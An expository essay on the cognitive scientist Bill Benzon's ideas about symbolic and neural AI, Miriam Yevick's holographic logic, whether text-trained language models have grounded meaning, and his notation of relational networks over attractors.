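# Bill Benzon on what language models lack, and on joining symbols to neural networks

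## Benzon's background and the case for two kinds of representation

William (Bill) Benzon is a literary scholar and cognitive scientist who writes about language, the mind and artificial intelligence on the blog New Savanna and the website 3 Quarks Daily. In the mid-1970s, while a graduate student in English at the State University of New York at Buffalo, he joined the research group of David Hays, a linguist who had run the machine translation programme at the RAND Corporation. Benzon received his doctorate in English in 1978 with the thesis "Cognitive Science and Literary Theory". In *Natural intelligence Revisited*, Benzon (2026) describes the thesis as mostly about literary texts and the computational networks that Hays's group used to model meaning.

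Benzon thinks that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work on relations between word forms and lack the links to the world that give words much of their meaning. He also thinks a full mind needs symbolic structure as well as neural networks. That view grew out of the problem of how to represent a bird, which he and Hays discussed in the 1970s.

### Symbols, neural networks and language models

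Symbolic AI consists of explicit symbols and rules that people write and can read. Wright (2026), who reported on the field in 1983, when this was the mainstream approach, compares it to a mathematician putting a practical problem into formal notation and working towards a solution. Hays's group used one form of it, the semantic network, a diagram or program in which concepts are nodes and labelled links show how the concepts relate. Benzon (2020), in *No meaning, no how*, gives an example from Brian Phillips, another of Hays's students, who wrote a system to tell whether stories about drowning were tragic. Someone had to write each node and link in its entry for "capsize", which is a scene with smaller scenes inside it: Horatio Smith is in a boat, and then the boat overturns.

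A neural network has many simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, instead of such entries. The connections between units vary in strength, and the network learns by adjusting those strengths in response to examples. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton compare the two approaches in *Deep Learning for AI*, the lecture for their shared Turing Award. In symbolic AI, a symbol has no internal structure and gets its meaning from its relations to other symbols. A neural network represents a word as a vector, a long list of activity levels, and similar words have similar vectors. If the vectors for Tuesday and Thursday are nearly the same, much of what the network has learnt about one day carries over to the other without anyone writing a rule.

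A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word from a large amount of text. GPT-3, which prompted Benzon to write on the subject in 2020, had 175 billion adjustable connection strengths. As Benzon puts it, its makers built only the system that built the model. Nobody wrote a grammar or a dictionary of concepts into it, and its makers could not look inside it and see what it had learnt.

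Benzon dates the collapse of the symbolic enterprise to the mid-1980s. Researchers had to code their models by hand, which was slow, and the programs were expensive to run. Common sense knowledge made both problems worse because there was no end to it. To follow a story about a capsized boat, a program needs to know that people cannot breathe water, that wet clothes are heavy and that help may be far off, and each addition makes the model larger. Benzon took part in the symbolic work, and his explanation of its collapse is brief. Neural networks did not take over immediately. Bengio and colleagues describe a wait for graphics processors, large datasets and ways of training many layers, and they date the dramatic victory in image recognition to 2012.

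### The bird and its feathers

Benzon tells the story of the bird in a draft introduction to a primer on a notation he adapted from the linguist Sydney Lamb. He and Hays were looking at a semantic network for a typical bird, in which component links ran from a node for the bird to nodes for its head, body, left wing, right wing and tail. Each of these parts needed a node for every feather on it, and feathers have parts of their own, a shaft with barbs attached. Nobody thinks of thousands of parts on seeing a bird, but if the representation consists of a parts list, the list has to be right, and the method gave them no way to decide where to stop.

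Benzon found a solution in a book they were studying at the time, William Powers's *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). Powers argued that the brain represents the world in a fundamentally analogue way, by continuously varying quantities, rather than digitally. Benzon proposed to keep the bird as a single node in the symbolic system and to run a "representation" link from that node to a sensorimotor schema, an analogue pattern in the perceptual system. He could then restore the nodes for the main parts. In his fuller diagram, the head, wings and tail each have a node linked to the matching part of the schema. No node stands for a feather, because anyone who wants to know about the feathers can look at the bird.

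How detailed a person's schemas are then depends on what the person needs. A crude schema is enough to tell birds from mammals. Telling robins from starlings takes a finer one, though most of the extra detail can stay in perception. People with a strong interest in birds develop rich schemas and rebuild much of them in symbols. They may count every feather in a wing, but they won't count every barb, though they know the barbs are there and could count them.

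Hays based a model of cognition on this idea in *Cognitive Structures* (1981). Benzon regards it as a solution to what was later called the symbol grounding problem, the question of how the symbols in a system come to be about anything outside it. The idea does remove the need for the parts list, but it assigns separate roles to symbols and percepts more than it explains how grounding works, since the representation link only marks where the two meet. It doesn't explain how a schema picks out birds in the first place, and for that Benzon and Hays turned to the work of a mathematician.

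### Yevick's two ways of identifying an object

Miriam Yevick (1924–2018) took her doctorate at MIT in 1947 and spent most of her career teaching at Rutgers. Her paper "Holographic or Fourier Logic" appeared in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in 1975. Three years later she discussed what the paper's ideas might mean for psychology in a short commentary on an article by John Haugeland about cognitivism.

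The argument starts from how a hologram works, which Benzon and Hays explained in an essay on metaphor. A laser beam is split in two. One half bounces off an object onto a photographic plate, while the other, the reference beam, goes straight to the plate. The plate records the interference pattern the two beams make, and every part of the scene leaves a trace on every part of the plate. When the reference beam shines through the developed plate, the image of the object reappears. The same mathematics can compare patterns as wholes. If the holographic image of a printed page is combined with that of a single word, every occurrence of the word on the page lights up.

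Yevick asked how sharp such a match is. Her objects were thin white shapes on a black background. Matching a shape against itself amounts to sliding a copy over the original and measuring the overlap at each displacement *s*:

C(s) = Σ f(x) · f(x + s)

Here f(x) is 1 where the shape is white and 0 elsewhere, and the sum runs over all positions x. The sum is always largest at s = 0, where the copies coincide, and how fast it falls on either side determines how sharp the bright spot is. The outline of a square ten cells wide has 36 white cells. If one copy slides one cell sideways, 18 cells still coincide, because the top and bottom edges mostly overlap the originals. After a slide of five cells, 10 still coincide, so the bright spot is smeared. If 36 white cells are instead scattered at random over a large field, a slide of one cell leaves almost no overlap, and the spot shrinks to a point.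 The outline of a Chinese character lies somewhere between these two cases.

Simple shapes, however, are easier to describe. "A square, ten cells wide" is enough to draw the first shape, while the scatter takes a list of 36 positions. A complex object is therefore easiest to identify by matching it whole, because its description is long and its match is sharp. A simple object gives a blurred match but has a short description, so it is easiest to identify by describing it. Yevick thought faces followed the same rule: the more complex someone's features, the more distinctive the face and the easier it is to recall.

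In her 1978 commentary, Yevick imagined a mind with a store of familiar objects, a holographic device for matching and a language for description. Faced with something new, it can look for a description of acceptable length or for stored objects that resemble it. Which works better depends on how complex the new thing is. Benzon (2025), in *What Miriam Yevick Saw*, quotes her speculation that thought moves constantly between the two. People master something when they can recognise at a glance what they once had to spell out, and they gain new rational knowledge when they analyse in words what they had grasped only as a whole. Yevick saw both modes at work even in mathematical logic, where people recognise a numeral by its shape and a rule also generates it from the one before. These were suggestions, and the mathematics behind them concerned optical patterns.

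### The figural principle

Benzon and Hays (1988), in *Principles and development of natural intelligence*, proposed five principles of information processing in the nervous system and based one of them, the figural principle, on Yevick's work. They redrew her contrast as a pair of curves and named it Yevick's law. One curve shows how complex a symbolic description must be to identify an object, and the other shows how complex a holistic schema (they used the word "Gestalt") must be to identify it equally well. The description is simpler for a square, a circle or a cross, but the schema is simpler for a face or a Chinese character, where an equally precise description would be more complex than the object itself.

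They were most interested in the middle region, where the curves come together and neither method is efficient. They placed natural language there, among other things, and argued that objects in this region call for interweaving the two methods. Benzon reprints their dense formal definition. In plain words, one recognises small pieces of a scene holistically, states in symbols how the pieces fit together, and sets that assembly inside a broad impression of the whole, so that each analysis checks the other.

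Yevick wrote about visual identification, and Benzon and Hays extended her distinction to every sense. Benzon admits this was a leap, of a kind theoreticians often make, and calls the habit "annoying, if not flat-out hubristic". In 2025 he added that, as far as he knew, nobody had done the mathematics for anything beyond vision. This is a serious gap, because language, the case of most interest for AI, is among those without a proof. For sounds, smells or sentences, the rule that a longer description goes with a sharper match is only an analogy. In 2026 Benzon asked ChatGPT to assess the 1988 paper, and it replied that the empirical specifics had "aged unevenly" while the central agenda had held up. He was content with that, though a chatbot's opinion is poor evidence either way.

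### Neural networks as holograms

Benzon has since applied Yevick's distinction to the debate about how to build AI. Benzon (2026), in *Miriam Yevick now has a Wikipedia Entry*, calls it fundamentally the same as the one between symbolic and neural systems, with neural networks on the holistic side. He points out that Fourier analysis applies both to Yevick's method and to convolutional networks, the kind that won the 2012 image competition. These networks slide small filters across a picture much as her method slides one pattern across another.

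Neural networks resemble holographic filters only in part. Moya, García and Ferreira (1996), in *Projection invariant pattern recognition*, say the main drawback of optical correlation is its high sensitivity to deformations of the object. Trained networks can learn to tolerate deformation. Bengio and colleagues describe methods that crop, rotate and blur the same picture and teach the network to produce nearly the same vector each time. They also attribute the success of deep networks to compositionality, meaning that each layer combines simpler features from the layer below into more abstract ones. That sounds much more like identifying a thing by its parts than matching it whole. A neural network is therefore an impure example of Yevick's holistic mode, and what is true of a holographic filter may not be true of a neural network.

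Benzon makes a bolder conjecture about language models in notes he calls "quick and dirty", where he proposes that the model is a holographic memory. In this analogy, the 175 billion weights are the plate, with all the training texts superposed on it, and the prompt is the reference beam. Just as a beam lights the whole hologram, the model sweeps its whole memory for each new bit of text. Benzon connects this with the ability of chatbots to rewrite a plain paragraph in the style of Hemingway. In the essay on metaphor, he and Hays had discussed Homer's comparison of Achilles with a lion and proposed that the mind uses one image to filter the other, leaving the fighting style they share. He suggests that a chatbot does the same with texts.

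*Fourier Holography Techniques for Artificial Intelligence* defines associative memory as memory that recalls a clean pattern from a damaged or distorted one, and traces the concept from holography into artificial neural networks. A language model that completes a half-remembered quotation behaves rather like that. But many distributed memories store their contents on top of one another and search them all at once, and Benzon offers no prediction in his notes that would distinguish a hologram from the others. He starts by treating the comparison with holography as a metaphor and believes it is more than one, but the evidence so far supports only a metaphor.

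Geoffrey Hinton also came to neural networks through the idea of the hologram. In a conversation with Neil deGrasse Tyson, transcribed by The Singju Post, he recalls a school friend telling him in the 1960s that memories might be spread over many brain cells, an idea inspired by holograms, and says he has wondered ever since how the brain stores memories. In WNYC Studios' *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, he calls vectors of neural activity "much more like holograms" and contrasts them with symbols, saying one can tell only whether two symbols are the same or different. He and Benzon start from much the same picture of memory but disagree about what else a mind requires.

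### Whether one network could do both

Benzon quotes Geoff Hinton to represent one side of the present controversy. "I do believe deep learning is going to be able to do everything," Hinton said in MIT Technology Review's *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020). Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. Hinton expected it to need quite a few conceptual breakthroughs, particularly in getting vectors to carry out reasoning, and a massive increase in scale, since GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and the human brain has about 100 trillion synapses. He guessed that symbols exist only in the external world and that the brain works internally on vectors.

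The Turing lecture makes a similar argument. Bengio and colleagues concede that scaling alone will not fix the deficiencies of deep learning, and that the networks of the time were weak at tasks requiring a deliberate sequence of steps. They propose designing networks that can do what symbolic AI aimed at, such as recombining pieces of knowledge and handling abstract variables, while still working with vectors. In December 2024, in a series of dialogues with the chatbot Claude, Benzon compared the lecture with Yevick's paper and found the same two modes in both, under different names. But he thought the lecture lacked Yevick's pairing of each mode with a kind of object. From that pairing he derived a definition of intelligence as the capacity to assign computing power to symbolic or holographic processes as the problem requires.

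Benzon (2026) puts the point more strongly in *LLMs, the nature of language as a computational object*. He argues that the world we live in makes both modes necessary, "Not contingently necessary, but logically so", and that the debate over neural and hybrid systems is therefore "still born". Claude supplies most of the argument in that dialogue, but Benzon himself refers to Yevick's "proof".

Her result is too weak to support that conclusion. Yevick's abstract presents a "tentative model", and she compares two particular methods. Under the law that Benzon and Hays drew from her result, a holistic schema *can* identify a square, but it has to be more complex than a description would be. Enough computing power can handle that added complexity. The comparison also doesn't rule out a single network that learns both methods, matching wholes in some of its circuits and working through descriptions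 in others, which is roughly what Bengio and colleagues hope to build. Benzon was more cautious when a reader responded to his notes by mentioning that holography was generally familiar. He answered that Yevick may or may not have been on to something, and that he knew of nobody who had followed it up.

Benzon's one piece of evidence from current practice is that language models do better when they write out intermediate steps before answering. He interprets this as a neural system using external memory, as people do when they calculate on paper. The improvement does suggest that step-by-step symbolic work adds something that a single pass through the network lacks. But the same network writes and reads the steps, so the evidence supports the need for two kinds of process without showing that each requires its own kind of machinery.

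Benzon is closer to Hinton on how the brain works than the slogans suggest. He accepts that the brain's basic processes are not symbolic and rest on what Hinton calls "big vectors of neural activity". But he maintains that the highest levels of human intelligence are best understood in symbolic terms, and he uses a notation adapted from Lamb to show how neural activity might implement symbols. Hinton doubts that the brain contains any symbols. In artificial networks, at least, researchers can look for symbols directly, and what they find will be stronger evidence than the optics of squares and Chinese characters.

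## Why Benzon says language models lack grounded meaning, and the replies

Language models learn from text, and Benzon has a separate argument about what text leaves out. He made it in a July 2020 blog post, which he collected with several others the next month in a working paper, *GPT-3: Waterloo or Rubicon? Here be Dragons*.

### What the training text contains

The argument uses three terms from semiotics, the study of signs. A signifier is the form of a word, such as its spelling or sound. The signified is the concept the word expresses, and the referent is the thing in the world it refers to. Someone who knows English has all three for "dog". OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 500 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Benzon calls them "bare naked signifiers" because each one is only a spelling.

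The people who wrote the text had the other two. Benzon says a writer has a structured model of the world with many dimensions, which syntax maps onto a single line of words. GPT-3 has access only to that line, but the line has an order because the writer was trying to describe something or make sense of it. Even novelists attend to how the world is. The text therefore mixes the structure of human minds with the structure of the world, and GPT-3 recovers the mixture. Benzon calls the result a "simulacrum of the interaction between people and the world", and adds, "There is no meaning there. Only entanglement." Readers who find meaning in the output put it there themselves, because they are used to treating written forms as whole words.

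The idea that a word's neighbours can settle its meaning goes back to a 1949 memo on translation by Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation. Weaver imagined reading a book through a mask with a hole one word wide. A reader who sees "fast" cannot tell whether it means rapid or motionless. If the hole also shows enough words on each side, the reader can tell.

Martin Kay, a computational linguist who had worked with Hays, thought this hid a gap. In remarks on receiving a lifetime achievement award, published in 2005, he argued that the ambiguities left after a proper linguistic analysis are questions about the world, such as what it would be reasonable to believe or fear in a given situation. Nobody had a computer model of all that, so researchers used statistics about neighbouring words instead. Kay called this an "ignorance model" and advised people to have "only the most limited expectations"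 of it. Benzon says Kay's point is more or less his own. Kay's phrase still fairly describes what the statistics replace in a model trained only on text. But his forecast was wrong, because he was talking about words very close to one another, and models that take in much longer stretches of text have far exceeded the expectations he recommended.

Benzon already felt the difficulty in 2020, when he thought that both his critique from first principles and the fact that the systems work were "unassailable".

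Kevin Lacker put a series of questions to GPT-3 and published the answers on his blog. It answered sensible questions well, saying for example that a giraffe has two eyes and a frog has four legs, but it also said that Lacker's foot had two eyes and that the sun and a blade of grass had one each. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 couldn't respond that a question was nonsense. Benzon connected such failures with the analogue, perceptual kind of representation that he had proposed for the bird. Much common sense concerns the physical world, and he wondered whether only robots could acquire it.

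Lacker's questions are now of historical interest. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* contrasts the early models, which critics dismissed as "autocomplete on steroids", with current ones, which often seem to understand the physical and social worlds in a deep, humanlike way. Models that good would probably no longer say that the sun has an eye. The old answers also have a simpler explanation, which is that GPT-3 continues text. When the answers to earlier questions about eyes were all numbers, another number is a likely continuation.

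### Intention, relationality and adhesion

Benzon took the idea of meaning apart in March 2023, in comments on the blog of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He reposted them on the forum LessWrong as *The issue of meaning in large language models (LLMs)* (2023). His analysis has two steps:

meaning = intention + semanticity

semanticity = relationality + adhesion

The plus signs only list components. Intention is what a speaker is doing with the words, and it can change while the semanticity stays the same. For example, "John is absent today" is a statement with one intonation and a question with another, and "That's a bright idea" can mean that the idea is stupid.

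Relationality consists of a word's relations to other words. Pine, oak, maple and palm are kinds of tree, and trees grow, die and burn. A language model can capture such relations in its word vectors, which act as points in a space with many dimensions. The standard example is a sum:

king − man + woman ≈ queen

Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" leads to a point near "queen", because the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". This surprised Benzon for a second or two, and then he thought it made sense, because he had learnt from Sydney Lamb to think of a word's meaning as its position in a network of relations.

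Adhesion links a concept to the world. Benzon's example is salt and NaCl. People know salt through their senses, mainly by its taste. NaCl is a compound of sodium and chlorine, an idea that makes sense only within a chemical theory that took a long time and many experiments to work out. The two terms also refer to slightly different things, since NaCl is pure by definition and salt contains impurities. A model that has read a great deal of chemistry may therefore have a good grasp of NaCl, which is defined largely through other concepts, but it has never tasted salt.

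Abstract words seem to be a problem for this scheme. Nobody can see or taste charity, and if other words define it, its adhesion looks like more relationality. Benzon answers with a definition from Hays, in which charity is when someone does "something nice for someone else without thought of reward". A story about a woman who clears the snow from a stranger's path at night and goes home before anyone is awake fits the pattern in this definition without needing any of its words. Benzon says that this pattern connects "charity" to the world.

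Benzon concedes more with this answer than he seems to notice. A pattern that runs through many stories is the sort of thing a language model can learn from text. If a model can sort charitable acts from selfish ones in stories it has never seen, it has learned the pattern. Benzon can still say that the pattern connects to the world only for someone who knows what snow or a stranger is. But then the model's trouble with abstract words comes from its trouble with concrete ones, and his argument depends on words like "salt". In the LessWrong discussion he similarly said that a significant set of words get their semanticity from their adhesion to the physical world.

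Benzon notes that his distinction between relationality and adhesion roughly matches the one others draw between inferential and referential meaning. *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* similarly separates context, which includes the world people live in, from "co-text", the numerical relations between one part of a text and another. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach Benzon's conclusion by arguing that words need certain kinds of intention behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have the right kind. Benzon thinks philosophers who reduce meaning to intention are wrong, and his own case depends mostly on adhesion, so someone could accept either argument and reject the other.

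### The coloured dots

Benzon proposes a thought experiment to show what a language model has to work with. He imagines replacing every word in the training texts with a coloured dot, giving each distinct word its own colour, and training a model on the strings of dots. The model would learn how the colours are distributed, just as a language model learns how words are distributed, and when prompted with a string of dots it would produce more dots. Benzon sees no meaning anywhere in this, but a person could read the output if the dots were turned back into words.

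He says the change to dots removes adhesion but leaves relationality untouched, which is how he explains the fluency of language models. He calls them "relational engines". In his account, a speaker follows a path through the space of concepts and expresses it as a string of words. From enough strings, a model can infer the words' positions relative to one another and then produce new paths. Benzon wants to know how many dimensions and how much text this takes for a given number of concepts. He offers no formula and warns readers that he is making up that part as he goes.

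A computer only ever handles codes for words, so replacing the words with dots takes nothing from the model, though human readers can no longer see the words. The experiment is a good illustration of how much readers contribute, but it can't show that the model lacks anything it needs. A commenter called B333 had already pointed out that the dots would preserve patterns in the text. For example, English texts put a man on a horse far more often than a horse on a man, because people ride horses and not the other way round.

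Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, report something close to a partial test. They replaced most or all of the content words in English texts with random nonsense strings and asked language models what the texts meant. One model turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". The sentence alone could equally mean "He bought a green hat", so the model presumably used the surrounding passage to get so close to the original. The result shows how much of a word's meaning the rest of a text can determine, which fits Benzon's account of relational engines. The test differs from the coloured dots because the short grammatical words stayed in place and the models had already learnt English from ordinary text.

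### The objections on LessWrong

The most persistent critic in the LessWrong discussion, who posts as gjm, asked Benzon to imagine people much like us on another world. They know nothing of Earth or its languages, and they receive everything ever written in English, without pictures. Gjm thought that thousands of them, working for years, could decode much of it.

Gjm described how they might go about it. They would notice that the writing uses a small set of symbols and that spaces divide it into units. They could learn the numerals from page numbers and some mathematics from lists of primes. Units that occur in similar surroundings would fall into groups much like nouns and verbs. Then they could look for physics. An inverse-square law would suggest that the text near it concerned planets and stars, and from "planet", "rotate" and "year" they could work out the seasons. Maxwell's equations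 would lead them to "light", and discussions of the spectrum to the names of colours. They might not be able to work out a few things, such as which side is left.

Benzon called this hand-waving. He asked how the decoders would find the word for apple, or know whether their own world had apples, and how they would tell a children's story from a prayer. These are fair questions about particular words, and nobody can prove that the project would succeed, but the questions don't answer Gjm's main point. Gjm needed only some of the text to be decodable to show that word forms, without their original readers, hold information about the world. Benzon's own 2020 account implies that they do, since he wrote that the strings are "coupled with the world, albeit asynchronously" and would otherwise collapse into an unordered pile.

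He could have given a better reply. The decoders have lived among stars and seasons, and they succeed by matching the relations in the text to things they already know, so they supply the adhesion themselves. The story shows that relations in text are enough for a mind that already has contact with some world, but it leaves open whether they are enough for a system that has never had any.

Benzon also argued that if texts contained meaning, people could read foreign languages without learning them. Gjm rightly answered that this doesn't follow, because an encrypted letter is full of information that only someone with the key can use. Benzon responded that saying texts "contain" meaning is a misleading metaphor. That may be true, but gjm's point about information doesn't depend on the metaphor.

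The objection about the Higgs boson is harder for Benzon to answer. Most people who can say that the Higgs boson is heavier than a proton know it from reading and have never been near a particle detector. Gjm compared two chains. In one, physicists at CERN make measurements and write about them, and a person reads the text and repeats the fact. In the other, a language model trains on the text and repeats the fact. Both chains start with contact with the world, and everything after that happens through words. If adhesion can pass along the first chain, Benzon has to explain why it can't pass along the second.

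Benzon replied that this was more than he could deal with at the moment. He turned to the long disputes over the word "meaning" and to the physical mechanisms that interested him more, and he never said where the two chains differ. One difference is that the person has lifted heavy things and seen things collide, and understands the physics partly by extension from those experiences. A text-only model has nothing equivalent. This supports Benzon's claim about the vocabulary as a whole but not about every single word, since a person's "Higgs boson" may have no more adhesion than a model's. Both the person and the model depend on a causal chain that starts in the world, but only the person also has experience to anchor the words. Gjm thinks the chain alone is enough for some meaning and Benzon thinks it isn't, and neither has an argument that would persuade the other.

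### How far Benzon's claim extends

Another reader called Benzon's view a new dualism, in which only humans can have meaning because humans are special. Benzon replied that he had said nothing of the kind. His argument was about language models. Multimodal systems, which take in images or sound as well as text, have access to the physical world that text-only models lack. "That changes things," he wrote. A reader also suggested that people's ratings, which companies use to train chatbots, ground the chatbots in what people want, even if not in the physical world.

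Benzon declines to take a side on whether machines think. In a January 2023 paper, he wrote that he believed the old arguments against thinking machines but that ChatGPT looked like a counterexample, so he would set the concept aside. In his view, saying that people think and machines don't gives no clue about what people do differently. He reprinted the paper's abstract on his blog in February 2026, including the claim that the ordinary concept of thinking no longer helps to distinguish human behaviour from ChatGPT's.

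He has said much the same about meaning. In the LessWrong discussion he said that "meaning" tells us nothing about how language models work. Yet the comment that started the discussion is headed "Meaning in LLMs (there isn't any)". If he is right about the word, denying that the models have meaning doesn't explain anything about them either. When gjm pressed him, Benzon said he was using "meaning" as a certain community of thinkers does, in a way that pretty much excludes language models, which makes his denial true by definition. His narrower claim, that a model trained only on text has no perceptual links of its own, is much more useful and doesn't require a definition of meaning.

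His recent writing keeps both tendencies. In *LLMs, the nature of language as a computational object, and arithmetic* (2026), he describes the output of a sufficiently large model as "a very convincing simulacrum of human language", almost the phrase he used in 2023. In *Computation, Chess, and Language in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he calls embodiment "a formal condition of intelligence", because a mind with a body has to deal with a complex world on finite resources. That is a reason why a body might shape how a mind computes, but it doesn't establish that words mean nothing without one.

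Philosophers have not settled whether language models understand language. Cheryl Chen, who teaches philosophy at Harvard, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not". In the same article, Keyon Vafa, who works on AI, says there is "definitely no consensus" on what it would mean for something to understand. Millière (2026) traces such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which more impressive models will not resolve.

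### What text-trained models know about perception

Researchers can test for the effects of adhesion more easily than they can test for meaning. If words like "salt" depend on the senses, a model trained on text alone should do worse with them than with other words, and training on images should help.

Text carries quite a lot of perceptual structure. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) gave text-only models prompts with sensory cues and found that the cues shifted the models' internal representations towards the intended sense, although the models had no sensory input. It also cites a 2021 finding that the vectors for colour words have a geometry that matches how people perceive the colours, and Patel and Pavlick's 2022 finding that text-only models could generalise spatial concepts such as left and right. Another result it cites, from 2025, is closer to what Benzon would predict.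 Text-only models' ratings of words matched human ratings best on properties unrelated to the senses or movement, and fell short on sensory and movement-related properties.

Images have helped less than one would expect from his argument. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) compared vision-language models, which learn from pictures as well as text, with corresponding text-only models. One task tested whether a model's representations of words captured sensory contrasts. Accuracy mostly ranged from 50% to 70%, and the vision-language models did no better than the text-only ones, and sometimes worse. BERT, an older text-only model, had the best score, 72.21%. Most models also represented visual words less well than words for the other senses, which is unexpected if pictures supply what text lacks.

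*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) used a different measure, perceptual strength, which is how strongly people experience a thing through each of their senses. It compared ratings from GPT-4 with those from GPT-4o, a similar model with more multimodal training, and found no clear advantage for GPT-4o in matching human ratings. The comparison is loose because it has to assume that OpenAI trained GPT-4o in much the same way as other recent multimodal models.

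These results are evidence against the idea that adding pictures is enough to supply adhesion, but weaker evidence that adhesion doesn't matter. Blind people have touch, hearing and a lifetime of conversation about colour, but in a 2019 experiment they had significant difficulty sorting animals by colour compared with sighted people. Words evidently fail to convey something about colour, at least to people. Pictures in a training set are also a poor substitute for what Benzon had in mind when he wrote about robots, and neither comparison involved a model that had learnt by acting on things. A fairer test of his view would take two otherwise similar models, let one handle objects while the other only read about them, and ask both the same questions about words such as "heavy" and "slippery".

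## Relational networks over attractors: how symbols could rest on neural activity

Benzon ended his 2020 working paper, *GPT-3*, by proposing that AI needed mental models of the kind that researchers had studied in symbolic AI. He thought the intelligence of systems like GPT-3 was "static and reactive". Engineers could build a symbolic model and a neural network separately and connect them, but Benzon was more interested in how a brain might make a symbolic model out of a neural network. In *Symbols, holograms, and diagrams* (2022), he asks, "How do we implement symbolic processes on a connectionist foundation?" "Connectionist" is an older term for "based on neural networks". "Implement" comes from programming, where a high-level language runs on the low-level instructions of a particular processor.

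He published his answer in a working paper, *Relational Nets Over Attractors, A Primer* (June 2022). According to *Eureka! Have I Found It?* (2022), he had sketched its notation in 2003 and posted notes on it in 2010 and 2011. He took it up again in the spring of 2022, when he applied unsuccessfully for a grant. He had called the notation an "attractor network" until he found that neuroscientists already used that term for a network of neurons whose activity tends towards an attractor. His own network shows the relations among a very large number of attractors, so he renamed it a relational network over attractors, or RNA.

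### Areas, basins and gates

Benzon assumes that the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, consists of many patches, each with its own pattern of inputs and outputs. He calls them neurofunctional areas, or NFAs. Their boundaries are not sharp and can move. To describe how NFAs behave, he relies on the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who treated medium-sized patches of the olfactory cortex as complex dynamic systems and studied how they react to smells.

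An attractor is a state that a dynamic system settles into, and its basin is the set of starting states that lead to it. A system with a single variable is enough to show this:

dx/dt = x − x³

If x starts at 0.2, its rate of change is positive, so it grows until it reaches 1, where it stops. If it starts at −0.2, it falls to −1. The attractors are 1 and −1, and their basins are the positive and the negative numbers, respectively. If x starts at exactly 0, it stays there. A patch of cortex has a huge number of variables, and Benzon supposes that it has many basins, which together make up its attractor landscape.

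Nobody can picture a space with that many dimensions, so Benzon borrows the conceptual spaces of the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors. A conceptual space has a few dimensions, each a quality that can vary. The dimensions for colour are hue, brightness and saturation, and similar colours lie close together. Benzon assumes that each area of cortex corresponds to one such space, a low-dimensional projection of the area's activity, as a shadow is a flat projection of a solid object. Gärdenfors placed these spaces between connectionist models and symbolic ones. Benzon takes the theory at face value, and the match between the basins in a patch of cortex and the regions of a conceptual space remains an assumption.

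The notation for connecting the areas comes from Sydney Lamb, who developed it for linguistics in the 1960s. Lamb (2016), in *Linguistic structure*, explains it with the words "boy" and "toy", which share a single piece of structure for "-oy" in his network. When someone hears "boy", activation spreads from "-oy" towards both words. Each word has an AND node, which passes activation on only if all its inputs are active. The node for "boy" passes it on because "b" is also active, while the node for "toy" blocks it because there was no "t". An OR node needs only one active input. The labels in Lamb's diagrams are only for the reader, like "I-95" beside a road on a map, and the network would work the same without them.

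Benzon states his own version most briefly in *What's AI?* (2019). The nodes are still AND and OR gates, but each line between them now stands for a basin in some area. An exclusive OR connects the basins within an area. This follows from the dynamics, since a system is in only one state at a time and so can't be in two basins. An AND connects different areas, so that particular basins in several source areas must be active together to activate a given basin in a target area. This is a further assumption about how areas influence one another.

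Lamb and Benzon also disagree about what the diagrams depict. Lamb identifies a node with a column of cortex, typically 75 to 80 neurons, and the lines with nerve fibres. In early notes, reprinted at length in *William Benzon* (2011), a post on another blog, Benzon warns against thinking of attractors as physical things. Dissection would never reveal an attractor or a gate, because they are features of how the activity of a whole patch changes. An anatomist could in principle look for Lamb's nodes, but checking Benzon's would require recording a patch's activity over time.

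### How this differs from a semantic network

In *Eureka! Have I Found It?*, Benzon diagrams the same facts about dogs as a semantic network and as a relational network. In the semantic network, links labeled VAR, for "variety", connect the nodes for "beagle" and "collie" to a node for "dog". The diagram specifies no processing, so a programmer has to write separate procedures to draw conclusions from the links. In the relational network, the nodes are gates, the content is on the lines, and the diagram itself determines what activates what.

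But the diagrams are harder to read. Benzon had drawn thousands of semantic networks but only about a hundred of the new kind, and he had to imagine each of them laid out on a sheet of cortex. In an interview with Buzilă (2025), *Language, the Mind and Everything*, Lamb says he used to think relational networks would be good for describing languages, but they proved very difficult to read. He still finds them useful for understanding how the mind works.

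Another difficulty of doing without labels is telling kinds from parts. A semantic network labels "a beagle is a kind of dog" and "a tail is part of a dog" differently, but a network of gates has to distinguish them through its connections alone. Lamb used to represent kinds with an OR node. By *Reply to comments* (Lamb 2018), he had come to think of a category as a territory in the cortex, with its subcategories as smaller territories inside it. Benzon's fourteen-statement summary of his model has no rule for either relation.

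### A lemon, and a fruit with no gate

An invented example shows the rules at work. Suppose one area of cortex responds to colour and has basins for yellow, green and red. A second responds to shape (oval, round or long) and a third to taste (sour, sweet or bitter). Each area can be in only one basin at a time, so together they have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. All three send signals to a fourth area, which has a basin for each familiar fruit:

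yellow AND oval AND sour → lemon

green AND round AND sour → lime

yellow AND long AND sweet → banana

When someone tastes a lemon, the first three areas settle into their basins for yellow, oval and sour, and the fourth settles into its basin for lemon. The word "lemon" has its own basin in the language network. The two basins are coupled, so the fruit can bring the word to mind, and vice versa.

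If the fruit is green, oval and sour, none of the three gates fits. Under a strict AND, the fourth area then has no basin to enter, though a person would probably take the fruit for an unripe lemon. Benzon acknowledges in his summary that "provision needs to be made" for this situation, but he doesn't make it.

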